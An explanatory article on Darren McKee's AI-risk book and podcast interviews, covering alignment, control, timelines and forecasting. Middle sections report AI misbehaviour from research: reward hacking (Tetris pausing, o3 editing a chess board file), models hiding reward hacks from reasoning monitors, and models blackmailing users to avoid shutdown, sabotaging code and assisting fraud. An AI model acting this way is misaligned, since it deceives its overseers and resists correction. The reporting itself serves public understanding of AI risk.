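# Darren McKee's AI risk interviews: For Humanity and other podcasts

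## Darren McKee, his book and the For Humanity interview

Darren McKee is a Canadian policy adviser, podcaster and author who explains the risks of advanced artificial intelligence to general audiences. In 2023 he published *Uncontrollable: The Threat of Artificial Superintelligence and the Race to Save the World*. From November of that year he made the book's case on a series of podcasts, arguing that AI systems may come to exceed human abilities, that nobody knows how to guarantee control over them, and that ordinary people can help make a bad outcome less likely. One of his hosts was John Sherman, a former television journalist whose show, *For Humanity*, covers human extinction from AI and, by his own description, nothing else.

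McKee came to the subject from policy work. When he appeared on the podcast Skeptics' Guide to Emergency Medicine, SGEM (2026) introduced him as a senior policy adviser and analyst with more than 17 years' experience. He has also worked as a foresight analyst, which means exploring several plausible futures to expose assumptions, without ranking them by probability. The biography in Data Skeptic's *Uncontrollable AI Risks* adds an MSc, a master's in public administration and a seat on the board of advisors of AI Governance and Safety Canada, a national network. It also says that *The Reality Check*, the critical-thinking podcast McKee hosts, has over 4 million downloads. Qwoted's *Darren McKee* has nearly the same text but gives the figure as 4.5 million, so the wording presumably comes from McKee. Neither version lists any research in machine learning. This isn't a serious flaw in someone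 who explains the subject, but it means that his claims about how AI systems behave depend on the quality of other people's research.

### The book and its vocabulary

*Uncontrollable* covers what is happening in AI, then what problems it could bring, and finally what people can do about them. McKee wrote it for people who have never followed the debate. The London Futurists podcast, which interviewed him about the book, quotes the philosopher William MacAskill calling it the "most accessible and engaging introduction" to AI risk he had read, and Max Tegmark of MIT calling it balanced and up to date. Endorsements are poor evidence of a book's accuracy, and Tegmark was already a public advocate on the issue, but these are better evidence that the book is an introduction for beginners.

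Two of its terms describe levels of ability. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. An argument that holds for superintelligence may fail for AGI, since opposing a machine that matches a competent person is very different from opposing one that far surpasses everyone. McKee uses "superintelligence" in his book's subtitle, while Sherman says in the standing description of his show that AGI could kill everyone.

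Both definitions concern performance, so neither requires a system to be conscious. In *Uncontrollable AI Risks* (Polich, 2023), McKee discusses whether an AI needs consciousness to count as AGI. Listeners keep raising this question. One example in the AI Risk Network's *For Humanity* listing is Elena Schlossberg, who has campaigned against data centres in Virginia for 12 years. She told Sherman in 2026 that she understands intelligence to include self-awareness, which she did not think current models had. She still thought that AI could end mankind by making mistakes too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to reverse. Someone who shares her definition can therefore deny that AI is intelligent and still hold most of the same concerns about it.

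The other two terms are *alignment* and *control*. McKee discussed the difference between them when Spencer Greenberg interviewed him for Clearer Thinking's *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined* (2023). McKee uses alignment to mean whether an AI does what we want in the way we want, and control to mean whether we can stop it if it doesn't. If someone asks an AI agent to clear an overfull inbox and it deletes every message, that is a failure of alignment, because the inbox is empty but not in the way the owner wanted. Whether the owner can stop the deletion halfway is a matter of control.

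A system can have alignment or control without the other. A misaligned system that its users can switch off is a nuisance and may be expensive. An aligned system that nobody could switch off would do no harm as long as it stayed aligned, but that is a lot to assume. McKee is concerned about systems that are neither aligned nor under control. The distinction also suggests the fallback of controlling AI models before anyone has worked out how to align them. Sherman later asked Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on technical AI risk, whether developers could do this. The conversation took place in September 2024, according to the episode notes in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast For Humanity*.

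Given this vocabulary, McKee chose a strong title. Taken literally, *Uncontrollable* means that nobody could stop a superintelligence that had gone wrong. The subtitle mentions a race to save the world, which implies that people could still win it. The two are consistent if McKee means that a superintelligence would be beyond control if companies built one with anything like present methods, but that people still have time to improve the methods or to refrain from building it. The main thing a reader has to decide about the book is whether a superintelligence built that way would be beyond control.

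### The run of interviews

McKee's interviews began on *Conspiracy Skeptic* in November 2023. In December he appeared on Greenberg's and Kyle Polich's shows, and in *Darren McKee on Uncontrollable Superintelligence* (2023) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In January 2024 he talked to Jim Davies, in an episode announced in Carleton University's *Minding the Brain on AI and Existential Risk* (2024), and to Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse for Consistently Candid's *Darren McKee on explaining AI risk to the public* (2024). Coleman Snell interviewed him that spring (Snell, *Superintelligence, AI, and Extinction with Darren McKee*, 2024).

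| Date | Podcast | What it covered | Transcript or other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Goals AI might develop, speed of machine thought, self-preservation, planning for several scenarios, safety proposals | Topic list with timestamps |
| 7 December 2023 | Clearer Thinking | Failures of imagination, decisions under uncertainty, alignment and control, tribes within AI | Transcript |
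| 27 December 2023 | Data Skeptic, with Polich | What counts as AGI, consciousness, harmful uses today, regulation | Show notes |
| January 2024 | Minding the Brain, announced by Carleton University | The book and the possible threat to civilisation | Announcement |
| 29 January 2024 | Consistently Candid | Best arguments for worry, common objections, following the debate as a non-expert | Show notes |
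| Late January 2024 | *For Humanity*, episode 13 | "Uncontrollable AI" | None found |
| 3 May 2024 | On What Matters, with Snell | The central case for concern, deepfakes | Transcript |
| 6 January 2026 | SGEM | The book, for a medical audience | Show notes |

The hosts of London Futurists asked McKee for the date by which he thought superintelligence was 50% likely to exist, and for his p(doom), his estimate of the probability that it proves catastrophic. An episode listed on Podchaser began more gently, with what AI is. His co-hosts on The Reality Check also interviewed him, in *A Chat With Author Darren McKee*, mostly about the difficulty of writing a first book and its main lessons.

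All but one of the interviews in the table fall within about five months of each other, when GPT-4 and its contemporaries were the best models the public could use. Most of McKee's recorded argument therefore consists of expectations about systems that did not yet exist. Any changes in his views are most likely to appear in the only interview from 2026.

### Sherman and his show

Sherman worked in television news before he opened Storyfarm, a media company. He had won a Peabody Award by the age of 29, and he also won a duPont-Columbia Award and a national Emmy. A friend's post, Brockel Press' *John Sherman Literally Everyone on Earth Will Die Thats What He Wrote* (2023), describes how he became interested in AI risk. He called himself an optimist "to my core" and a lover of technology until March 2023. That month, just after the release of GPT-4, he read an article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky,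 who had worked on AI safety for more than 20 years. He said that one article changed his outlook on the future.

Sherman released a trailer for *For Humanity* on 25 October 2023 and the first episode, "Please Look Up", five days later. MyPodcastData reprints his notes for the early episodes. He aimed the show at people with no technical background and opened with what he considered the two biggest unsolved problems in AI safety, alignment and interpretability (working out why an AI system does what it does). He then interviewed Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, in two parts. For episode 6 he cut together highlights of the Munk Debate on AI, held in Toronto that June. He called Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, who argued that AI threatens human survival, "Team Save Us" and their opponents, Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, "Team Kill Us". He told listeners that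 the names were his own.

From December 2023, he wrote in his notes that the podcast "is not journalism. But it's not opinion either". He said it assembles existing facts to show "the unthinkable probable outcome", which is that everything alive on the planet dies. By August 2024 he was also calling it a long-form public service announcement.

The problem with this is the word "probable". It is a fact that some AI developers have warned of extinction, but whether extinction is probable is a judgement, and Sherman's own guests have reached very different ones. In September 2024 he hosted a debate between Yampolskiy, whose p(doom) was 99.999%, and Liron Shapira, a technology executive and podcaster, who put his at 50%. Sherman's own figure at the start was 75%. In April 2026, according to The AI Risk Network, he gave 75–80% on a timeline of two to five years. Estimates this far apart cannot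 all be existing facts, and listeners would do better to treat them as sincere, reasoned opinions.

Sherman first subtitled For Humanity "An AI Safety Podcast" and had changed it to "An AI Risk Podcast" by mid-August 2024. The AI Risk Network, which belongs to the Baltimore nonprofit GuardRailNow, now publishes the show. On a fundraising page in Sherman's name, *Stand With Us In The Fight To Prevent Human Extinction*, GuardRailNow complains that the public is "being left out of the conversation" and offers podcasts and videos as the remedy.

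In between, he worked, apparently briefly, for a larger organisation, the Center for AI Safety. He mentioned the appointment on air in May 2025. The Center's announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, credited his show with more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers after 18 months. *Dirk's Quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, relayed a tweet by Shapira that said the Center had fired Sherman for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI labs if they understood the risk. This account is second-hand. Commenters on the thread disagreed sharply over it. Some accused the Center of giving in to pressure, while one argued that such remarks come dangerously close to encouraging violence.

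When The AI Risk Network published *Amplifying AI extinction risk awareness before it's too late*, an appeal for further donations, $160,000 of the roughly $199,000 it had raised still came from the Center. A commenter on the appeal asked why the videos had so many views and so few likes, and whether someone had bought the views. A team member replied that such ratios vary widely and that the network had recently prioritized reach. The network spends part of its budget on advertising, which could innocently produce the same pattern. Either way, the audience figures are weak evidence of how many people listened attentively.

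The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity* now covers a wide range of subjects, though its description still says it is "solely about the threat of human extinction". Episodes from 2025 and 2026 include ones on young people's job prospects, a woman who calls a chatbot her husband, and local fights over data centres. In Brussels in March 2026, Sherman debated Max Winga of the campaign group Control AI over whether campaigners should lead with extinction or with harms people can already see. McKee appeared earlier, when the show had a narrower focus.

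### Episode 13

Sherman's interview with McKee is episode 13, "Uncontrollable AI". Podcast directories list it under Monday, 29 January 2024, which is probably the date of the trailer. In November 2023 Sherman usually released a trailer on Monday and the full episode on Wednesday, and he was still doing so in the late summer of 2024. If he followed that schedule here, the full interview appeared on 31 January. This is uncertain, because he released at least two of his first five full episodes on a Monday. The running time would show whether the listing is the trailer or the full episode, since his early trailers lasted between one and three minutes and his early episodes about half an hour or more.

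No transcript, recording or full set of show notes for the conversation has turned up, so it is unknown what McKee told Sherman about timelines, public awareness or what listeners should do. His other interviews are not a reliable guide, since guests adjust what they say to suit their hosts.

Judging by what each has said elsewhere, Sherman and McKee do differ in manner. Sherman wrote in the notes to his second episode that the makers of AI have "no idea how to control their technology". When he joined the Center for AI Safety, he said that extinction meant "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered". McKee's interviews are more tentative. Greenberg asked him about threats nobody has yet imagined and about how to make decisions under uncertainty without freezing. The Future of Life Institute said its episode was about how AI "might be difficult to control", which is much milder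 than the title of McKee's book. He and his host spent about 16 minutes of that episode on planning for several different scenarios, which suggests he isn't certain of the outcome.

Some of this contrast comes from how the interviews were presented, since the hosts, not McKee, wrote those summaries, and Sherman is more open in conversation than in his notes. He has interviewed Jad Tarifi, a chief executive who hopes to see trillions of AGI-enabled robots by 2035, and he let the filmmaker Daniel Roher argue that a vastly smarter machine might just as well be a benevolent guide. But the two men do have different claims to defend. If the chance of disaster were 5%, Sherman would be wrong about the probable outcome, while an argument for precaution based only on what could happen would still hold.

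## Why McKee thinks advanced AI could escape human control

McKee told Greenberg on Clearer Thinking that he could have put a question mark after the title *Uncontrollable*. He left it out because he wanted people to notice how severe the problem was, and he noted that his subtitle refers to a threat, not a certainty. He argues in the interview that people could lose control of an advanced AI if several things go wrong together.

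### Several failures at once

McKee thinks the danger arises when alignment and control both fail and the AI's abilities develop too fast for anyone to correct either failure in time. He told Greenberg that solving any one of these three problems largely relieves the other two. For instance, slower development would make failures of alignment and control less pressing.

The condition about speed is partly a worry about surprise. Greenberg feared that a sudden jump in ability would make safety tests useless, since tests that worked on one generation of models might not work on the next. He mentioned language models that developers had built to produce human-like text but that turned out to do simple maths and some coding, which nobody had thought to look for in earlier models. McKee agreed that such leaps were a primary concern and said they were one reason he wrote the book.

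Some hypothetical numbers, which are not McKee's, illustrate the argument. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an advanced AI is misaligned and a 30% chance that control then fails. The chance of both is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, or 12%. Halving either number halves the result, and reducing either to zero removes this danger. Sceptics can use the same arithmetic to argue that a disaster becomes less likely with each additional failure it requires.

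However, 12% is only correct if 30% is the chance that control fails *given that the AI is misaligned*. Someone who estimates 30% for AI systems in general and then multiplies has treated the two failures as independent. They probably aren't, because haste could cause both. Suppose companies are equally likely to develop AI carefully or in a rush, with these invented chances of failure:

| Development | Misalignment | Control fails | Both |
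|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Rushed | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Average of the two | 40% | 30% | 16% |

The averages are still 40% and 30%, but the chance of both failures is now 16%, higher than the 12% given by multiplying the averages, because the failures tend to occur in the same rushed projects. Preventing the rush would address this shared cause and reduce the risk to 2%, far more than halving either average would.

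Some evidence suggests that an AI model's faults are related. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* reports that models which cheat more on multi-step tasks also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as ones about a software tool that doesn't exist. It suggests a general tendency to bluff, or a common cause such as the developer's priorities. Both behaviours are failures of alignment, so the correlation doesn't establish that alignment and control fail together.

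### Loopholes

McKee's book introduces alignment through the Three Laws of Robotics, which govern the robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction, to show that simple rules don't really work. He gave Greenberg the example of an algorithm that somebody had asked to play Tetris and not lose. It "just paused the game indefinitely", he said. He thought most people don't expect machines to behave like lawyers looking for loopholes.

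The real episode was more complicated. The program, playfun, dates from about 2013, and its programmer never told it not to lose. A companion program examined a recording of a person playing and picked out numbers in the console's memory that tended to go up. Playfun then tried many sequences of button presses and kept the ones that raised those numbers. In Tetris, placing a piece earns a few points, so playfun seems to have placed pieces as quickly as it could, without fitting them together, and it never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

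It could do this only because the person in the recording had pressed the start button to get through the menus, which made that button one of the program's available moves. In another game, Bubble Bobble, playfun paused for about a thousand frames until it found a promising sequence, then resumed and killed three monsters. The programmer guessed that pausing counted as modest progress because some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising.

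McKee's version is simpler, but the original supports his point at least as well. The program inferred a measure of success from human behaviour, not from a carelessly written instruction, and that measure was a poor substitute for playing well. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means meeting a measure of success without achieving what people intended it to capture.

McKee also gives the example of a host who runs out of time before a party and stuffs the mess into a closet. The room looks clean, which is all the guests can check. Unlike the Tetris example, this one shows a shortcut that also hides the evidence. It is a weaker comparison in that the host understands what tidying means, while playfun had no concept of the game's purpose.

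*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told more recent AI models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game's environment in 88% of its runs, including by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly. The earlier o1-preview attempted something similar in 36% of 123 runs. Cheating was the only way to do as instructed, so we can't infer from these rates how often the models would cheat on ordinary work. But the experiment shows that a model can find a loophole in a setting far less confined than a games console.

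Developers can now also measure how often a model hides its reward hacking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any production model. The training put pressure on the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Features of its solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. Mentions of hacking stayed about constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline.

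This bears on whether the failures McKee describes are independent. Developers read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour, which makes it a means of control. In this training run, the model ended up showing more signs of misalignment, and its reasoning became less informative about them. It was only one small run, but it shows that the two problems can grow together.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. McKee's argument doesn't depend on cheating becoming more common, but a real decline would lower the chance of misalignment. Google's result is a reason to check whether models are actually cheating less or only mentioning it less.

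In all these cases, somebody knows what they want from the AI. In McKee's other example, four people trying to order one pizza want different things. One wants pepperoni, one wants no meat, one wants only cheese on half, and they may not agree on the restaurant. Making machines more obedient would not settle their dispute, and McKee expects disagreements about ethics to be harder to settle.

### Why people might not switch it off

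In McKee's account, people at first don't want control over AI, because it is useful and often delightful, and companies can make a lot of money by putting it into office software, personal assistants and military systems. Society later reorganises itself around the technology, which makes backing out very expensive.

McKee's example is the phone. You chose yours, so it seems to be under your control, but it would be hard to use one without accepting the user agreements or connecting to the internet. You could perhaps give it up, but you would lose a lot. This is a fair description of one person's position, but a whole society isn't necessarily as stuck, because a legislature can change the terms that a single customer has to accept.

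McKee's example for the collective case was the internet. Hospitals, city infrastructure and global commerce depend on it, and engineers built it to keep working when parts of it fail. It has no kill switch. Countries and businesses would have to agree in advance on when to use one, which McKee found very implausible, and the switch would be an obvious target for terrorists. When Greenberg also asked about technical obstacles, McKee replied that an advanced model might one day run on many servers in many countries, under governments that differ in their willingness to act.

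This is reasonable as a claim about the whole world, but governments do cut off their own countries. Egypt's government took nearly the entire country offline for about five days in January and February 2011, during the protests against President Mubarak, and Iran's imposed a near-total shutdown for roughly a week in November 2019. Both accepted large economic losses, so high cost alone won't stop a government that believes its survival is at stake. But neither government could switch off the internet anywhere else, so these cases don't undermine McKee's point about international agreement.

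The comparison is also too pessimistic about some AI systems, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can stop offering it, whereas nobody owns the internet. This doesn't apply to models people can download. Connor Leahy, another guest on Clearer Thinking, argued that there would be no shut-off button, since companies were building AI into infrastructure and open-source systems were already running on hobbyists' machines. Greenberg added that the problem would remain even if 90% of companies installed one.

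Greenberg's main objection to McKee was that the internet doesn't resist a shutdown, while a smart AI agent might have an incentive to subvert the people trying to stop it. McKee agreed. He called his analogies "mental stepping stones" and said that systems which act in pursuit of goals are far more concerning than the internet. The objection therefore doesn't undermine his conclusion, and even adds to the worry, but it does limit what the analogy can prove. The internet is evidence that shutting down a system people depend on is disruptive, but separate evidence is needed to show whether an AI would resist being shut down.

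Some evidence now exists. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported in 2025 that models from across the industry showed misaligned behaviour in experiments, and that in some scenarios models would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown. Their 2026 update, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, adds cases in which models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Because researchers designed the blackmail scenarios, the results show what models could do under pressure, not how often they do it in normal use. Still, these are observations, whereas Greenberg's 2023 objection rested on what an agent might do.

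More reliable AI would misbehave less often, but it could also make people more dependent on it. Reliability, one of the topics of McKee's Future of Life Institute interview, therefore affects the two halves of his argument in opposite directions. People won't let a system that fails every day handle a hospital's scheduling, but they may well trust one that fails once in five years, and by the time it fails, nobody remembers how to do the job without it.

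### Speed, insight and goals

When Greenberg asked what makes AI unlike earlier dangers, McKee named its speed, insight and capability. People have no experience of opposing something that processes information so quickly. An AI that thinks fast can't always act fast, because building a factory or running an experiment takes time, however clever the planner. Its advantage would be greatest in work that consists entirely of computation and communication, such as software or finance.

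McKee worries about insight because an AI might understand the world in ways that people don't. Baking cookies takes more knowledge than it seems to, and as far as anyone knows, no other species has done it. People also lived with Wi-Fi for years before researchers showed that its signals can reveal where someone is in a room. An AI might make many discoveries of this kind, and it is hard to defend against a method nobody has thought of. On Data Skeptic, McKee discussed the broader idea of AI surpassing human understanding of the universe. Having their own AI would help defenders if it were about as capable as the one they were defending against and they could trust it, which again raises the problem of alignment.

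McKee doesn't think an AI needs to be conscious to escape human control. He gave consciousness about a paragraph in his book, because a virus can do great harm without being conscious. He took a similar view of goals, saying, "They act as if they have goals. That's good enough." The Future of Life Institute's listing groups AI goals and the "virus analogy" in one 12-minute part of the interview. A virus behaves as though it were trying to spread because natural selection preserved viruses that spread. Training likewise reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, so an AI can look purposeful whether or not it has a purpose.

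This shows that an AI could do harm, but not that it would resist being stopped. Playfun acted as if it wanted to avoid losing at Tetris, yet it would have done nothing if its programmer had closed the window. It was a narrow AI, a system limited to one kind of task, and it could affect only the game. McKee spent 13 minutes discussing narrow AI and autonomy with the Institute, and another nine on whether AIs will seek self-preservation.

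The usual argument for self-preservation is that an AI can't finish its task after people switch it off, so preventing a shutdown serves almost any goal, even if the AI has no survival instinct. The argument applies only to a system that represents its own off switch as part of the world, can foresee a shutdown and interfere with it, and pursues its goal consistently enough for the interference to be worthwhile. A system with "as if" goals may meet these conditions, but McKee's short answer doesn't show that it will. The blackmail experiments are better evidence that it would than the virus example is.

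### Obedient AI and human power

Greenberg also raised a danger that would exist even if AIs obeyed people. A company might control a billion very smart AIs and use them to run the world, or one person might impose their values on everybody else. McKee said he worries about this. His book mentions it but doesn't give it a chapter, and he treats it as part of the alignment problem, since anyone who talks about aligning AI with "our values" has to say whose values they mean. He noted that nobody elected Sam Altman of OpenAI or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to decide the fate of the world. Even if researchers solved the technical problem, he said, the question of who makes the decisions would remain.

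That answer is hard to reconcile with the argument about several failures, in which either alignment or control is enough to remove most of the danger. A would-be dictator's ideal AI does exactly what its owner wants and can always be stopped by its owner, so progress on both problems could make this outcome more likely.

McKee can avoid the contradiction by using "aligned" broadly, to mean an AI that causes no problems for anyone, and he assumed such an AI at one point in the interview. But then engineers can't achieve alignment by themselves, because it also involves resolving the quarrel over the pizza. He saw no obvious solution. He suggested more conversation and more democratic forums, and hoped that people could muddle through as they often have before, though he didn't want to rely on that.

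## Timelines, the chance of disaster and acting under uncertainty

McKee thinks people could lose control of advanced AI, but he doesn't claim to know when. *Uncontrollable* has one chapter on timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability, and another on how risky such AI would be. He told Greenberg on Clearer Thinking that separating the two questions helps him work out what someone disagrees with.

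### Separating the date from the danger

McKee points out that people may say no for different reasons when asked whether a highly capable AI will cause harm in the next five years. Some may expect such an AI very soon but think it will be harmless, while others may think it would be terribly dangerous but is decades away.

In an invented example, one person thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2035 and a 50% chance that it then proves catastrophic. Another puts these at 50% and 10%. Both therefore think there is a 5% chance that it arrives by then and proves catastrophic. If rapid progress convinces both of them that superintelligence will certainly arrive by 2035, the first person's estimate of catastrophe rises to 50% and the second's only to 10%. Better benchmark scores should therefore worry the first person far more, while the second has more to learn from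 evidence about how AI systems behave.

Greenberg said he often starts with the danger when he talks to newcomers. He asks them to imagine an AI that does a job as well as 99% of the people who do it now, and only later asks whether it is 10, 100 or 1,000 years away. This order helps keep them from dismissing the danger just because they think AI is far off.

McKee acknowledged that the separation isn't perfect. An AI that arrives in three years leaves less time for safety research than one that arrives in 30, so it is probably more dangerous. Multiplying the two probabilities therefore requires a separate estimate of the danger for each date.

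AI timelines can refer to several different events. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes the arrival of AGI, its spread through the economy, and the further step to superhuman AI. He expects the step to superhuman AI to take less time than the spread. If he is right, anyone who waits for AGI to transform ordinary workplaces before worrying about superintelligence will probably wait too long.

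### What McKee had to go on in 2023

McKee described several signals to Greenberg: surveys of experts, statements by leading figures on both sides, and Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. He said none was definitive and that you "have to piece it together".

In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer was a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. But when the question was about automating every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions should have roughly the same answer, so the 69-year gap suggests that the wording affects the answers about as much as what the researchers know.

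McKee said that Metaculus forecasts put AGI at 2030 or earlier, depending on whether one used the site's weak or strong definition. The strong definition requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. McKee's own definition covers only intellectual tasks, so an AI could meet it years before it met Metaculus's strong one.

He doubted all these signals mainly because AGI would be unprecedented. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash because there have been many crashes, and climate scientists have decades or centuries of data. Greenberg added that one can model chip speeds or spending growth, but perhaps not the things that matter most. McKee said that "everyone is kind of guessing", though he thought some guesses were better than others.

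Forecasters on Metaculus read the surveys and hear what the heads of AI companies say, so agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it looks.

### The dates and odds McKee gave

Bayesian Investor's *Uncontrollable* (2025), a review of McKee's book, gives the most specific report of his own timeline. According to the review, McKee predicts superintelligence in ten years at the start of the book, which would mean about 2033, but later says it could take 10 years or 30. The reviewer accuses McKee of overconfidence in general but thinks this wavering reflects the disagreement among experts fairly well.

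According to the review, McKee defines superintelligence at that point as AI that can do any intellectual task at or above the level of a human expert. This is easier to reach than AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, so ten years is a less bold prediction than it sounds.

In the London Futurists episode *What is your p(doom)?*, released on 18 January 2024, McKee gave his p(doom) and the date by which he thinks superintelligence is 50% likely. The show notes include neither figure, and no transcript that gives them has turned up.

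McKee told Greenberg that even a "one to five, maybe 10 percent chance of great harm" would affect how people should prepare. He was describing what somebody might believe and didn't present those numbers as his own p(doom).

Even if the missing p(doom) were found, it would need some interpretation. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* collects estimates that people have stated and marks which outcome each one refers to, because the outcomes differ. The definition in the London Futurists notes leaves open whether a catastrophe has to kill everyone and when it would have to happen. The period matters a lot when comparing AI with other technologies, whose safety limits are mostly yearly or per-use rates. A 10% chance of disaster spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, but over five years it is about 2.1%.

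McKee's ten years, his estimate of when superintelligence would exist, also differs from the figure in The AI Risk Network's description of Sherman's show, *For Humanity, An AI Risk Podcast*. The description gives the earliest dates for extinction, saying AI could kill everyone "in as soon as 2-10 years".

The later record contains very little on dates or odds. Snell's description of the 87-minute interview on On What Matters in May 2024 gives no numbers. In December 2025, McKee's own podcast released a bonus episode sharing the book's introduction because, according to Roach (2025) in *The Introduction to Darren McKee's Uncontrollable*, AI safety was "still underrated yet imperative". This suggests that the podcast's hosts still thought the subject urgent, but the introduction dates from 2023, so it can't show whether McKee had changed his timeline.

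McKee's January 2026 interview with SGEM was the best opportunity for an update on his timelines. The host listed uncertain timelines and expert disagreement among the book's six main challenges, but asked about alignment and the Three Laws of Robotics instead. These notes don't show whether McKee's dates have changed since 2023, or in which direction.

### Forecasting and foresight

McKee, who used to work in foresight, recommended it to Greenberg as an addition to forecasting. A forecast puts a probability and a date on a specific event, such as an 80% chance of rain tomorrow. With enough forecasts, you can check whether it rains on about 80% of the days when the forecaster said 80%. Foresight explores possible futures without assigning them probabilities, so nobody can score it this way.

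In McKee's exercise, you imagine that AGI arrived in 10 years, then in 20, then in 30, and ask each time what must have happened. For 10 years, you might suppose that companies kept improving present methods by adding computing power. For 20, you might suppose a chip shortage or several years of little progress, and for 30, perhaps a war or an international ban. (These examples are not McKee's.) If you can't imagine what would delay AGI for 30 years, you have found an assumption you didn't know you were making.

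McKee also uses foresight to trace consequences. When the image generator DALL-E appeared, for example, an analyst could have assumed that it would catch on and let more people make pictures. This might lead to more art, or less work for artists, and each possibility would have further effects. An analyst can then look for policies that would encourage the good outcomes or reduce the risks.

Greenberg objected that it is easy to generate scenarios like this but very hard to say how likely they are. McKee largely agreed. He said that with an open mind "very little ends up not being plausible", and that foresight doesn't lead to obvious policy recommendations. He suggested using history and trends to judge which outcomes are most likely, but that is itself a rough kind of forecasting. Foresight can keep people from planning for only one future, but they still need some idea of the odds to decide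 how much to prepare for each possible one.

### Predictions that failed

McKee uses several historical examples to persuade people that surprising things happen. The examples are mostly accurate, though some details weaken his point.

McKee says that *The Economist*'s preview of 2020 didn't mention COVID-19 or any pandemic. But the magazine published it in November 2019, and the authorities in Wuhan only announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December, so no editor could have named the disease. The omission of pandemics in general is a more reasonable complaint, but McKee is the only source for it. In October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held an exercise called Event 201, in which officials and executives responded to an imaginary coronavirus pandemic. The organisers later stressed that it wasn't a prediction. The exercise is a better argument for foresight than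 the magazine's omission, since people can rehearse for an event without knowing when it will happen.

McKee also says that *The New York Times* predicted that powered flight would take one to ten million years, and that it happened two months later. The editorial appeared on 9 October 1903, and the Wright brothers flew on 17 December. However, it was more a joke than a forecast, because its writer was mocking a failed flying machine by comparing inventors with the slow evolution of birds. McKee's other aviation example is stronger, because Wilbur Wright knew as much about the subject as anyone. Wright recalled in 1908 telling his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for 50 years.

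In his third example, McKee asks us to imagine someone in 2006 predicting that within 15 years a government would give away marijuana to get people vaccinated in a pandemic. He says this happened in Washington State. In fact, the state didn't supply the marijuana, but its Liquor and Cannabis Board allowed licensed shops to give one free joint to adults who got vaccinated at a clinic in the shop. Predicting even that would have sounded ridiculous in 2006.

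A more serious problem is that McKee picked examples in which the surprising thing happened, usually sooner than people expected. Another example, mentioned in the SGEM notes, comes from the book's introduction and concerns confident sceptics of nuclear power. Many predictions have failed in the other direction, including in AI. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Failures in both directions are a reason to widen one's range of dates rather than to expect AGI sooner.

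### Whether anyone can stay neutral

McKee told Greenberg that the many people who respond to this uncertainty by declining to take a side aren't quite neutral. Some people think AI will cause no problems and want nothing done, while others think AGI or something more threatening is two to five years away and want immediate action. People who do nothing because they don't know who is right support the first group through their behaviour, whatever their opinion.

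McKee said he wasn't 100% confident in this argument. Greenberg replied that people have limited attention and can't investigate every issue, so it often makes sense to accept the default. McKee thought that was fair and said he didn't want to condemn anyone.

The argument shows that doing nothing has consequences, and that being unsure doesn't excuse anyone from considering them. But it applies equally to asteroids, malaria and every other problem. Nobody can act on every problem, so a person still has to compare how likely and how serious they are, which the agnostic felt unable to do.

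Which side neutrality helps also depends on what happens by default. In 2023, doing nothing mostly meant letting companies continue. But if a government had already decided to impose strict controls on AI, doing nothing would help the people who wanted those controls.

### Starting before the problem arrives

McKee's other argument for acting early is that the world usually takes years, if not decades, to organise itself against a problem. If that is true, a problem 10 or 20 years away already needs attention.

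Delay is risky even if we don't know when the problem will arrive. Suppose society needs 15 years to respond. If the problem is 10 years away, work should have started 5 years ago. If it is 20 years away, people can wait 5 years, and if it is 30 years away, they can wait 15. For someone who considers these three dates equally likely, the chance that starting today is too late is one in three. Waiting six years would raise it to two in three.

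As evidence of slow responses, McKee said the world had just had a pandemic and was "not in any better position to deal with the next one". Greenberg doubted that McKee really believed this. McKee then said that the picture was mixed and varied by country, and that he wasn't saying people were no better prepared. He still worried that more people had turned against vaccines, which might make the public less receptive next time.

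This concession removes his most vivid example, but other examples support him, including some he gave Greenberg as successes. Campaigners launched the international effort to ban landmines in 1992, and governments signed a treaty in 1997. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases could destroy the ozone layer, and the treaty to phase them out followed in 1987. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. The delays range from 5 to 23 years, counting only the time to reach an agreement rather than a solution.

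Responses can be much faster. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome. But researchers had worked on the underlying technology for decades, so this case also supports starting early.

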